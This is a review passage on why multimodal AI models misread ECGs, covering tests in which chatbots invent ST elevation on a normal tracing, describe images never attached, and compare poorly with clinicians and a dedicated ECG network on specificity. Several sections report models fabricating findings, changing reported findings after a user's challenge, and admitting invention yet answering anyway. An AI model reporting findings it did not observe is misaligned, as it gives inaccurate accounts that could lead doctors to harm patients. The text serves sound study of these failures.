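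Some systems, such as *ECG-R1* (2026), accept a signal, an image or both. Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) used only the signal in *ECG-LLM*. They trained their model on 679,112 ECGs with questions and answers about each patient's heart, then tested it on 1,000 ECGs from the UK Biobank health study. It did best on heart rate, QRS duration and the direction of the QRS complex. It was less accurate on the QTc interval, which requires locating the end of the T wave, and weaker still on the timing of the P wave, the smallest wave of the heartbeat. A digital signal is not limited by image resolution, but the model still has to learn where each wave begins and ends. The ECG measurements in the test were rates, intervals, durations and axes, so a good score on them does not show that the model can measure an ST shift.

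## Why a model reports findings that are not in the tracing

Poor perception of the ST segment can explain why a model misreads an ECG, but not why its errors tend to be false heart-attack diagnoses. A model that cannot tell whether the segment is raised could just as easily call it level, as several chatbots did on the Göttingen ward. Yet in a test published in June 2026, six models each read the same normal ECG five times, and all 30 readings described a cardiac emergency.

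### Thirty readings of one normal ECG

Sinha, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) ran the test for Mercor, a company that sells datasets to AI developers, and describe it in *The Image Was Normal. AI Saw a Heart Attack*. They took the case from a collection of exam-style questions that each pair a written history with an image. A 56-year-old man comes to an emergency department with "acid" and discomfort in the epigastrium, the upper middle of the abdomen. His symptoms started that day after a lunch of spicy ceviche, and he feels slightly nauseous. He looks well, and his vital signs and blood tests are normal, including troponin. The question asks which ECG findings, if any, matter to the doctor, and what to do next. No run gave the correct answer, which was that the ECG was normal and the man could go home with treatment for acid reflux.

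The table shows the number of runs, out of five, in which each model reported each invented finding. A dash means that Sinha and colleagues do not mention the finding for that model. Hyperacute T waves are tall, broad T waves that can appear soon after an artery becomes blocked. "Tombstone" describes ST elevation so high that it merges with the T wave.

| Model | ST elevation | Reciprocal ST depression | Other invented findings |
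|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 5 | Hyperacute T waves (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | – | Hyperacute T waves (4), de Winter pattern (2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5 | 4 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 | 5 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | De Winter pattern (4) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 5 | 3 | "Tombstone" ST elevation (1) |

The models reported ST elevation in at least 25 runs and reciprocal ST depression in at least 17. At least five of the six models also recommended aspirin, anticoagulants and an immediate call to the catheterisation team. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.8 reported both ST elevation and the de Winter pattern, in which the ST segments in the chest leads start below the baseline. Both findings can be true only if the elevation is in some other lead, such as aVR.

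Thirty runs on one ECG cannot show how often these models invent a heart attack. The ECG was also normal, so it was not strictly a mimic. Mercor has a commercial interest in questions that models fail, and its article ends by inviting developers to buy them. Every model failed both of the article's cases on every run, so the company presumably chose them for that reason. Sinha and colleagues do not say who read the ECG or what further tests the man had. But even if the company had misread the tracing, some of the models would still be wrong, because their descriptions of its abnormalities differed from one another.

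Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models chose a diagnosis from the written story and then read the ECG to confirm it. Their best evidence comes from the other case, a photograph of a rash on a 12-year-old wrestler who had been hiking in a rural area. All 30 runs diagnosed the rash of Lyme disease and chose doxycycline, although the boy had cellulitis, a skin infection that calls for cephalexin. When the researchers supplied only the photograph, 21 of 30 runs gave the correct answer. They do not report repeating this test with the ECG. The models could evidently read the photograph, but chatbots have read ST segments badly even without a story, so the rash result may not apply to the ECG.

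### Descriptions of ECGs that nobody supplied

A model can describe an ECG it has not been given. For *Mirage*, a Stanford study released in March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models with no image attached. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. On average, the tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

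The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe "this imaging of my ECG" and give a final diagnosis, without attaching an image. They repeated the request 200 times with different random seeds. STEMI was among the most common diagnoses. Some runs answered "normal" or pointed out that there was no image, but across the five types of medical image in the experiment, diagnoses of disease outnumbered such answers.

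The prompt for these runs falsely stated that the message had one attachment. Asadi and colleagues included the line to imitate the text that software adds when a user uploads a file. In a separate experiment, the same line sharply raised the rate of invented descriptions. The 200 runs therefore show what Gemini 3 Pro writes when the prompt gives it reason to assume an ECG is attached. They do not measure how often it would overlook a failed upload.

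Asadi and colleagues distinguish these answers, which they call mirages, from hallucinations. A hallucination is a false detail in an otherwise real situation, as when the user supplies an ECG and the model reports ST depression that is not in it. In a mirage, the situation itself is false, because the model describes and reasons from an image that does not exist. A mirage can still lead to the correct answer if the question gives enough clues. By this definition, the findings in Mercor's test were hallucinations. Software that checks for a missing file would prevent a mirage, but it would not have helped the man in Miami.

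The two failures may still share a cause. During training, a model is given an image and a question and learns to predict the answer. If the words alone are enough to predict it, training does not penalise the model for ignoring the image. Asadi and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and say they have not identified the internal mechanism. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on yes/no questions about medical images, models were more confident when given an unrelated medical image (0.901 on average) than when given no image or a black one (about 0.79).

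None of this explains why the invented ECG so often shows a heart attack. The case story, or a general bias toward serious disease, could lead a model to that diagnosis. Learned phrases and the format of the requested report could then determine which findings it lists in support.

### The case story supplies the diagnosis

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the patient's story, the visual tokens and the model's own words. When an exam question describes a middle-aged man with apparent indigestion, the ECG often shows a heart attack. A model trained on many such questions may therefore give "heart attack" a high probability before it uses anything from the image. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an analysis of shortcuts in medical image questions, lists this as the "board-exam stereotype", a question that follows a memorised illness script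 in which one typical clue outweighs the image. The corresponding human errors are anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information) and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early). *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) found premature closure in the reasoning that models wrote about radiology cases.

A model can reasonably use a patient's history when interpreting an ECG. *Effectiveness of the GPT-4o Model in Interpreting Electrocardiogram Images for Cardiac Diagnostics* tested GPT-4o on the ECGs of 80 patients without their histories, and expected that adding them would improve accuracy. A history should change the model's estimate of how likely a heart attack is, but not its measurement of the ST segment's height.

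A doctor estimates the odds of a heart attack from the patient's story, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of what the tracing shows. If a model derives "ST elevation" entirely from the story, patients with the same story will get the same finding whether or not they have a blocked artery, so the finding has a likelihood ratio of 1. A doctor who treats it as an independent observation with a likelihood ratio of 8 counts the story twice.

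Several studies show that models follow text over images. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 correctly answered 877 of 2,000 questions from MedXpertQA-MM without the images. Guessing would get about 400 right, since each question has five options. Mercor's collection is a harder version of this benchmark. An older comparison, *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), paired clinical text with images that did not match it. Claude 3.5 noticed 35.0% of the mismatches and GPT-4o noticed 8.8%.

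The largest effect comes from chest X-rays, where models' answers followed the accompanying text rather than the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models whether 1,000 X-rays were normal or abnormal and supplied a text report with each. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right 83% of the time. When the researchers swapped in a report from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18% for GPT-5 and 17% for Gemini 3 Pro. When they instead kept the report, swapped the X-ray and still counted the original diagnosis as correct, both models scored 82%.

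These reports are a much stronger cue than a story about ceviche, because they can name the disease. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from the X-ray alone and 83% from the text alone, so the text was usually the better guide when the two disagreed. A model can therefore rely heavily on text because it reads images poorly. Adding five older reports that had little to do with the question, mostly about other parts of the body, lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro by no more than two percentage points.

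The evidence on ECGs is less direct. In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) gave four open models the records of emergency patients along with the right ECG, another patient's ECG or none. The right ECG did not consistently improve their predictions. However, the models were predicting intensive-care admission and deterioration rather than diagnosing infarction, and they did so poorly. Qwen3.5-4B's balanced accuracy for intensive-care admission was 52.3% with the right ECG, 52.5% with the wrong one and 53.4% with none, where guessing gives 50%, so it made little use of either the ECG or the text.

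In Mercor's test, at least four of the six models placed the supposed infarction at the front of the heart, which suggests that the patient's story was not the only cause of the invented findings. Epigastric pain and nausea are textbook signs of an inferior infarction, so a model that wrote its findings from the story alone should have reported them mainly in leads II, III and aVF. Many healthy people have some ST elevation in V2 and V3, and the models may have exaggerated it. Their training data may also have contained more descriptions of anterior infarctions than of inferior ones.

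An experiment could test whether the story causes the invented findings by keeping the ECG fixed and changing only the text. The simplest version would rerun many normal ECGs without the story, as Mercor reported doing for the rash. If the ST elevation disappears, the story caused it. Another version could change the symptoms from those of an inferior infarction to those of an anterior one. If the invented elevation moves to different leads, the model is deriving it from the text.

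### Findings that follow the answer

If a model settles on a diagnosis first and then reports findings to fit it, the findings should change when the diagnosis changes, even though the image stays the same. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reproduces an exchange about a real ECG where this happened. The model correctly diagnosed an anterior infarction and ruled out a posterior one, saying that the tall R waves and ST depression that a posterior infarction causes in V1 and V2 were "absent". The researchers then sent one message arguing for a posterior infarction, and in its next answer the model reported both findings in those leads.

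In another exchange, the model received a blank image instead of an ECG and first said there was nothing to interpret. When the user asked "are you sure?", it described findings, and later it described different findings that contradicted the first ones. It then acknowledged that it had invented the findings and answered the question anyway. A user's challenge differs from a case story, but in both exchanges the conversation changed the reported findings while the image stayed the same.

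Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, which used 60 questions from an Italian medical exam. They replaced each image with a blank placeholder and compared the models' explanations. On a question about an anterior heart attack, several models described ECG findings that matched one or another of the answer options. On a question about complete heart block, in which signals from the upper chambers do not reach the ventricles, GPT-5-mini chose the right answer but supported it with an invented difference between the atrial and ventricular rates. Felizzi and colleagues call this "answer-driven reasoning". Without the images, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 27.9, largely because GPT-4o refused to answer.

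The findings a model writes can influence its answer, rather than merely being added after the decision is made. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on radiology questions. They used another model to change one clinical detail in the written reasoning, such as whether an abnormality was present, then had the original model continue from the edited text. Among cases where the edit implied a different answer, LLaVA-Med switched to that answer in 73.5% and MedGemma in 61.6%. When the edit changed whether a finding was present, the rates were 86.0% and 74.3%.

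The diagnosis and the findings may therefore influence each other. A model that is already likely to diagnose a heart attack may write "reciprocal ST depression", and those words then make that diagnosis more likely in the text that follows. Bhowal and colleagues' method shows that later text depends on the stated finding, but it doesn't show where the finding came from. To test whether it came from the diagnosis, researchers could make a model begin its answer on one ECG with "STEMI", "pericarditis" or "normal ECG" and ask for the findings each time. If the reported ST level in aVL changes with the opening diagnosis, the diagnosis is producing the finding.

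### One phrase calls up another

Even after a model has settled on a heart attack, something has to determine which findings it lists. Textbooks, case reports and exam answers often mention reciprocal ST depression in the same sentence as STEMI. A model trained on them learns that the one phrase tends to follow the other. For a reader who measures the tracing, the diagnosis adds nothing to what the tracing already shows about the ST segment:

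P(depression | tracing, "STEMI") = P(depression | tracing)

When a model gets little information from the image, its probability of writing "reciprocal depression" after "STEMI" is close to the share of training texts in which the phrase follows "STEMI". The model then writes the finding because it is common in such texts.

Mercor's results only partly fit this account. Four models mentioned reciprocal depression in 17 of their 20 runs, and several answers used other stock terms, such as "de Winter" and "tombstone". But the association evidently does not always operate, since Claude Opus 4.8 reported ST elevation in all five runs and Sinha and colleagues list no reciprocal depression for it.

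Skin images provide better evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, found that MedGemma-4B often diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, in patients with other conditions. It labelled an image of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as basal cell carcinoma and described a "pearly or waxy" lesion, which is the textbook description of the cancer but matched nothing in the image. When the researchers covered the lesions in 200 images, the model still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually basal cell carcinoma.

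Models that write radiology reports make a related error. Radiologists' reports often compare a scan with the patient's previous one. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes how models trained on such reports without the earlier scans learn to write comparisons too, even for patients with no earlier scan. The models reproduce wording that usually appears in reports, which explains the error without a case story or a fear of missing a serious disease.

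Researchers could isolate this mechanism in ECGs by testing models on real anterior STEMIs without reciprocal depression, which make up about 30% of anterior STEMIs by the figure given earlier. Because the diagnosis of STEMI would be correct, a wrong diagnosis could not explain an invented depression. If a model is completing a familiar description rather than reading the tracing, it should report depression anyway. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) used the same idea with images of unusual anatomy, measuring how far models' answers were biased towards typical anatomy.

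### A preference for serious disease

A model may lean towards diagnosing STEMI because human raters rewarded cautious medical answers during its training, or because published ECGs show disease far more often than ECGs in ordinary practice do. Some caution is reasonable, since missing a heart attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. If a miss is *k* times as harmful, acting is the better choice whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), which is about 2% for *k* = 50. But a low threshold only justifies more tests or an earlier call to a cardiologist, not reporting ST elevation that the tracing does not show.

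The Stanford runs support this explanation. STEMI was among Gemini 3 Pro's most common diagnoses even though the prompt gave no symptoms, age or history, so a case story cannot have caused those diagnoses. The request for a "final diagnosis" may have contributed, although the model could answer "normal" and sometimes did.

Other results do not fit a general preference for serious disease. On the Göttingen ward, Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 never reported ST deviation, even in patients who had it. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 about a chest X-ray they had not supplied, it wrote a full report of a normal chest. MedGemma labelled an image of melanoma as basal cell carcinoma, which is far less likely to kill the patient. The model appeared to default to a familiar diagnosis rather than the most dangerous one. STEMI is both serious and very common in writing about ECGs, so either its seriousness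 or its familiarity could explain the Stanford runs.

A fair test would pair normal ECGs with stories that point just as strongly to something harmless. One story might describe a healthy man at a routine check-up whose doctor told him years ago that he has right bundle branch block, a conduction delay that is often benign. A model that takes its findings from the story should invent a wide QRS complex, while a model that favours serious disease should still report a heart attack. Adding stories about rare but dangerous conditions would show whether a condition's familiarity or its danger matters more.

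### A heading that has to be filled

A doctor may ask a model for a structured report with headings such as "ST segment", "Reciprocal changes" and "Diagnosis". Each heading suggests that there is something to write under it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured this effect outside medicine by asking 13 models questions that their inputs could not answer, such as the sentiment of replies to a social media post when no replies were visible. GPT-5.5 answered honestly in free text, but it invented an answer 40 times out of 40 when it had to fill in a required form field. Ten of the 13 models invented an answer every time. An option for "insufficient evidence" helped the leading proprietary models, but all nine open-weight models ignored it.

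A form can also reduce invented findings if it lets the model mark a finding as absent. *Generating Findings for Jaw Cysts in Dental Panoramic Radiographs* (2025), a small preliminary study with a GPT-based model, required the model to mark each kind of finding as present or absent, and the model then referred to nonexistent structures less often. The system also checked the answers and made the model redo inconsistent ones, so the form may not account for all of the improvement. Still, an ECG template that offers "Reciprocal ST depression: present, absent or cannot assess", unlike one that leaves a blank space after "Reciprocal changes:", makes a negative answer as easy to give as a positive one.

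Headings do not explain Mercor's results well, because the question included the words "what, if any, findings", which explicitly allowed for none. The question also included a request for the next steps in management, which may have suggested that the patient needed treatment. The Stanford prompt was more leading, since it called for a diagnosis inside a pair of tags and left no obvious place for doubt.

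Changing only the wording of the request would show how much headings matter. *HalluCXR* (2026) did this for chest X-rays with an open request for all findings, a yes/no question about one finding and a request for a list of possible diagnoses. *HalluCXR* warns that asking for possible diagnoses may encourage speculation when the image is normal. An ECG version would use the same normal tracings with no case story, and compare free text, a blank heading for reciprocal changes and a heading with "absent" as an option. If reciprocal depression appears mainly under the blank heading, the format is producing it. Restrepo and colleagues' X-ray study gives some idea of how much wording matters in general. GPT-5's answers to four versions of the same question, one of them a checklist, agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.753, so wording changed some answers but not most of them.

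### Evidence from inside the models

All these experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs, so they cannot show whether the model detected a level ST segment and then wrote something else, or never detected it. For open models, researchers can examine the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from those numbers. If the probe succeeds where the model's written answer is wrong, the activations contained the information but the model failed to use it.

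*MedProb* (2026) describes a model that over-interpreted a tissue image. The model correctly described a lobulated shape and a bluish colour, but then wrote that these were characteristic of a cartilage tumour and answered "yes" to a question whose answer was "no". A probe on the model's sixteenth layer gave the correct answer. Over-interpreting something that was really in the image was the most common error that the probe corrected. The models in Mercor's test could have made the same error by reading slight, normal ST elevation in V2 and V3 as an anterior infarction.

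Wang and colleagues found a similar gap without training a probe. MedGemma's vision encoder, used alone to match skin images with disease names, was on average 10.26 percentage points more accurate than the full model. The encoder therefore captured information that the full model did not use in its answers. But skin diseases differ in colour and texture, and an encoder that preserves those features may still lose a 1 mm ST shift.

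In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that invented descriptions have two origins. A model may answer from the text without using any visual information, or it may form a false internal image and answer from that. By probing the activations of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, they could often tell whether an answer resembled the one the model gave without the image. They found no such signal in the vision encoder, partly because many of the comparisons used the same image with differently worded questions, so the encoder's output would be the same each time. They call the two origins a hypothesis and have not tested whether either causes the errors.

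The equivalent ECG experiment would use tracings with a measured ST level in aVL and train a probe to recover that level from the activations at each layer of an open model. Researchers would then add a story that suggests a heart attack and collect the runs in which the model reports an ST depression in aVL that is not there. If the probe still reads aVL as level in those runs, the model encoded the correct level but overrode it in its report. If the probe fails even without a story, the model never had a usable measurement, and its description of aVL must have come from something else. Only the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could run the experiment on those models, because outsiders cannot see their activations.

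## How often models diagnose a heart attack in patients who have a mimic

*Specificity of the Occlusion Myocardial Infarction-Trained PMcardio "Queen of Hearts" AI-ECG* (Bennar, Garin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three chatbots and Queen of Hearts mistook a mimic for a heart attack. The study included 242 consecutive emergency patients seen in Fribourg, Switzerland, between 2010 and 2025 whose final diagnosis was pericarditis, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) or a mixture of the two. Angiography or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) had ruled out an obstructed coronary artery, and two cardiologists settled the diagnoses without seeing any AI output. The researchers gave each patient's first ECG to all four models and also checked it against the European Society of Cardiology's (ESC) millimetre criteria for STEMI.

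None of these patients had an occlusion, so every diagnosis of one was a false call.

| Reader | Specificity | False calls among 242 patients | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 95.0% | 12 | 20 |
| ESC millimetre criteria | 78.1% | 53 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.2% | 72 | 3.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 62.4% | 91 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 26.9% | 177 | 1.4 |

The journal abstract gives only the lowest and highest figures for the chatbots. The figure for each chatbot comes from Powerful Medical's July 2026 summary of the paper. The company makes Queen of Hearts, so it has an interest in the result, but its figures agree with the abstract wherever the two overlap.

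Bennar and colleagues measured only specificity, so the table doesn't show which reader is best overall. Software that always answered "no occlusion" would have scored 100%. Specificity does, however, limit how informative a positive reading can be. Because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, the likelihood ratio of a positive reading cannot exceed 1/(1 − specificity). Even if Gemini 3 detected every occlusion, a positive reading from it would multiply the odds of an occlusion rather than an inflamed heart by no more than 1.4.

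Only 53 of the 242 ECGs met the criteria for a STEMI, so at least 124 of Gemini 3's false calls, 38 of ChatGPT 5.2's and 19 of Claude Opus 4.5's were on ECGs that did not. A model may legitimately look for subtler signs of an occlusion on such an ECG, but in these patients it mistook something else for an occlusion.

Many of the ECGs also contained clues to the right answer. Queen of Hearts correctly ruled out a heart attack in 43 of the 53 that met the millimetre criteria. About three-quarters of those 43 had a notch at the J point, and the same share had a concave ST segment. In two-thirds, the ST elevation extended beyond the territory of one artery. PR depression, a classic sign of pericarditis, was present in only 30%.

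### False calls that are hard to avoid

Some patients with myocarditis have an ECG that nobody could safely tell from that of a heart attack. In *4 patients with ST elevation, infection, and elevated troponin* (Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, 2026), McArthur and McLaren describe a 25-year-old with chest pain and a recent streptococcal infection. The ECG showed inferior ST elevation with reciprocal depression in aVL, and troponin was high. Queen of Hearts diagnosed an occlusion, but angiography ruled one out, and an MRI then led to a diagnosis of myocarditis.

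McArthur and McLaren call this an appropriate false positive, because only angiography could exclude a blocked artery. They call a false positive preventable when the ECG already points to another cause and troponin is normal. This distinction concerns what the doctor should do, and the network's reading was still wrong, but it is a fair reason not to treat every false positive as a blunder.

In Fribourg, the network's errors followed this pattern. Its specificity was 97.7% in patients whose inflammation was mainly in the sac around the heart and 87.7% in those whose inflammation was mainly in the muscle. These percentages work out to 4 false calls among 177 patients and 8 among 65. Difficult cases of myocarditis cannot account for most of Gemini 3's errors in the same way. Even if it had called an occlusion in all 65 patients with mainly muscle inflammation, it would still have made 112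 false calls among the other 177.

Doctors also misread mimics. REBEL EM, an emergency-medicine education site, summarises a test in which emergency physicians wrongly diagnosed an occlusion on 28% of mimic ECGs, and cardiologists did so on 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's 30% in Fribourg is close to the emergency physicians' rate, but the ECGs were different and the doctors' set may have been harder.

The Fribourg patients have only one family of mimics. Ken Grauer, commenting on the same blog post, calls pure pericarditis rare in emergency practice and acute ischaemia far more common. Early repolarisation, left ventricular hypertrophy and old scars probably cause more false alarms than pericarditis because more patients have them. A chatbot's error rate on those mimics could be higher or lower than in Fribourg, and none of the studies below counts them separately.

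### Thirty-six patients sent for angiography

Akar and colleagues tested five emergency specialists, five residents, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Queen of Hearts on the same 36 ECGs. Every patient had gone for emergency angiography, so doctors had already suspected an occlusion in the 12 who didn't have one, and mimics were common among those 12. In February 2026, each chatbot read each ECG five times in separate conversations, and the researchers counted its majority answer. They also counted the majority answer of the five doctors in each group.

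| Reader | False alarms among 12 | Missed occlusions among 24 | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 4 | 1 | 2.88 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1 | 11 | 6.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 | 10 | 1.17 |
| Emergency specialists | 1 | 8 | 8.00 |
| Emergency residents | 6 | 9 | 1.25 |

ChatGPT 5.2 raised as few false alarms as the specialists, but it missed nearly half of the occlusions. Gemini 3 Pro made both kinds of error so often that its answers were almost no help in telling occlusions from mimics, and the residents did barely better. Queen of Hearts missed only one occlusion but raised four false alarms, more than ChatGPT 5.2.

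Twelve patients are very few for comparing false-alarm rates. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT 5.2's specificity runs from 61.5% to 99.8%, and even the difference between one false alarm and six was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

The majority vote may also make the chatbots look safer than they would be in use, because a doctor usually asks once. If ChatGPT 5.2 reported an occlusion in two of its five readings of a harmless ECG, the majority vote was a correct "no", but a doctor asking once would have had a 40% chance of a false alarm. The readings did vary, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 for ChatGPT 5.2 and 0.24 for Gemini 3 Pro.

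### Confidence and the Brier score

Akar and colleagues asked the chatbots to state their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100%. A doctor could not have used the confidence ratings from Gemini 3 Pro or ChatGPT 5.2 to pick out the errors. Gemini's median confidence was 95% for both correct and incorrect answers, while ChatGPT's confidence averaged 75.1% on correct answers and 72.7% on incorrect ones.

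The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from what happened:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave for an occlusion in answer *i*, and oᵢ is 1 if the patient had one and 0 if not. For a "no" given with 95% confidence, p is 0.05. That answer adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum if it is correct and 0.95², or about 0.90, if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

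ChatGPT 5.2 scored 0.230 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.400. Gemini's score is about what a model would get if it always gave its answer a 95% probability and was wrong on 16 of the 36 ECGs, as Gemini's majority vote was. ChatGPT's score is slightly better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. But two-thirds of these patients had an occlusion, so answering 67% every time, without looking at the ECGs, would have scored 0.222, better than either model. The prompt did not reveal that proportion and described every patient as at moderate risk.

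### False alarms in ordinary chest pain

Two members of the same Turkish group had already tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on a larger sample. *Accuracy of GPT-5 and GPT-4o in diagnosing STEMI from 12-Lead ECGs* (Kokulu, Akay and Sert, 2026) included 117 patients with a STEMI confirmed by angiography and 117 patients of similar age and sex who had chest pain but no STEMI. The researchers showed each ECG to three emergency specialists, three cardiologists and the two models, and asked, "Is there a STEMI?" Each model answered three times, on different days.

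GPT-5 diagnosed a STEMI in 85.5% of the STEMI cases, about the same as the doctors. It also diagnosed one in 45.6% of the controls, compared with 7.7% for the cardiologists and 13.1% for the emergency specialists. Its positive likelihood ratio was 1.9, against about 11 for the cardiologists. If one in twenty patients with chest pain had a STEMI, a STEMI diagnosis from GPT-5 would raise the probability from 5% to 9%, and one from a cardiologist would raise it to 37%.

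GPT-4o detected 76.9% of the STEMIs, and its accuracy was 55.9%. Because the two groups of patients were the same size, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so GPT-4o gave false alarms for about 65% of the controls. GPT-5 had better sensitivity and specificity in the same patients, which is firmer evidence of improvement between versions than any comparison across studies.

The researchers chose the controls by age, sex and symptoms, not for having a mimic, so many presumably had unremarkable ECGs. A false-alarm rate near one in two is harder to excuse in such patients than in patients with pericarditis. GPT-5 also tended to give the same answer on all three days (Fleiss' kappa 0.76), so asking it again would have produced most of the same false alarms.

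Chatbots overdiagnosed heart attacks even more in patients resuscitated from cardiac arrest, whose ECGs are difficult for anyone to read. In *Artificial intelligence versus human expertise*, Silwanis, Eder and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT (the abstract does not give the version) and EKG Analyst, a chatbot built on a GPT model, on 97 of them. Both chatbots caught every completely blocked artery, but only because they labelled nearly all the ECGs as occlusions, according to Powerful Medical's summary. Silwanis and colleagues call this "undifferentiated overdiagnosis". The chatbots' AUCs for a complete blockage were 0.456 and 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, while human experts reached 0.735 and Queen of Hearts 0.846.

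A study of children suggests that models' false alarms are not limited to heart attacks. In *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, Saraç, Paydaş and colleagues (2026) gave 264 children's ECGs to ChatGPT (which they identify as GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 in "Thinking" mode and Microsoft Copilot in "Smart" mode. Three paediatric cardiologists had judged 120 of the ECGs normal, a category that included early repolarisation and other harmless variants. ChatGPT called 28 of those 120 clinically significant, Copilot 58 and Gemini 76.

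The models flagged a modestly larger share of the abnormal ECGs than of the normal ones. The likelihood ratio of a positive answer was 2.05 for ChatGPT, 1.26 for Gemini and 1.21 for Copilot. Gemini flagged all 22 of the urgent rhythm disorders, but it also flagged 169 of the 242 other ECGs. The study tested for any significant abnormality, and its list of diagnoses contains no infarctions, so the result is evidence about over-calling in general, not about false STEMI diagnoses.

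### Models that miss more infarctions than they invent

On the Göttingen ward, the models' usual error was missing an ST deviation. *Performance of Generalist Multimodal Large Language Models in 12-Lead ECG Interpretation* (2026), a conference abstract by Soubh and colleagues on 70 ECGs from that hospital, adds Grok-4 and Perplexity to the models already described. Each of the eight models detected fewer than a quarter of the ST deviations that suggested poor blood supply.

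Doctors from Prince of Wales Hospital in Sydney presented two more studies at the ESC Congress in August 2026. *Multimodal large language models miss two-thirds of STEMIs on electrocardiograms* (2026) found that false-positive diagnoses were concentrated in mimics and normal tracings, according to the rest of its title. *Multimodal large language models demonstrate consistently low accuracy for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026) was a benchmark of 599 cases. The titles include no model names or false-positive rates, so the results cannot be compared with the figures above. They do indicate that the same group of models can miss most real infarctions and also diagnose false ones.

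The most favourable result comes from a Portuguese hospital, where Miranda, Gerardo and colleagues reviewed every call-out of the coronary team from January to November 2025 (*ChatGPT-Assisted ECG Interpretation Can Help in the STEMI Activation Pathway*, 2026). They had ECGs for 176 of the 220 patients and asked ChatGPT 5.0 about each, "Based on this ECG, is there an occluded coronary artery?" ChatGPT answered yes for 126 of the 152 patients who turned out to have a severe narrowing that needed urgent treatment, and for 4 of the 24 who did not. Two of those four had normal arteries, one had a coronary spasm and one was having a repeat angiogram.

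That gives a specificity of 83.3% and a likelihood ratio of about 5, much better than GPT-5's results in the study by Kokulu and colleagues. Of all the patients, 86% had the disease, compared with 96.9% of those for whom ChatGPT's answer was yes. Miranda and colleagues emphasise the 96.9% figure and suggest that it could reassure a doctor who is unsure whether to call the team. But where one patient in twenty has a blocked artery, a "yes" with the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability from 5% to only 21%.

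ChatGPT's "no" answers were dangerous to rely on, because 26 of the 46 patients who received one had a severely narrowed artery. If the hospital had cancelled call-outs whenever ChatGPT answered "no", it would have spared 20 patients an unnecessary emergency procedure and delayed treatment for 26 who needed it. Miranda and colleagues say that doctors should not use ChatGPT to exclude an occlusion. The specificity is based on 24 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 95%.

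A small pilot at a state hospital in Ankara had even better results with older models. *Multimodal AI-Assisted Diagnosis and Management of Cardiac Emergencies* describes a system in which GPT-4o read the ECG, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned about the case and Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated the risk. It diagnosed 30 of 32 patients correctly. Nine of the 32 had pericarditis or myocarditis, so at least seven of those nine diagnoses were right. The score doesn't show how well GPT-4o read the ECGs, because a patient's history can make up for a poor ECG reading or lead to a wrong diagnosis despite a good one.

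### Over-calling and under-calling

A model may over-call a condition (diagnose it too often) or under-call it (diagnose it too rarely). Either tendency can hide an inability to tell patients apart, as on the Göttingen ward. The table therefore compares how often each model diagnosed the condition in patients with and without it.

| Model and study | "Yes" in patients with the condition | "Yes" in patients without it | Likelihood ratio |
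|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Kokulu and colleagues | 76.9% | about 65% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, Kokulu and colleagues | 85.5% | 45.6% | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.0, Miranda and colleagues | 82.9% | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Akar and colleagues | 58.3% | 50.0% | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT 5.2, Akar and colleagues | 54.2% | 8.3% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5, Soubh and colleagues | 21.4% | 23.2% | 0.9 |

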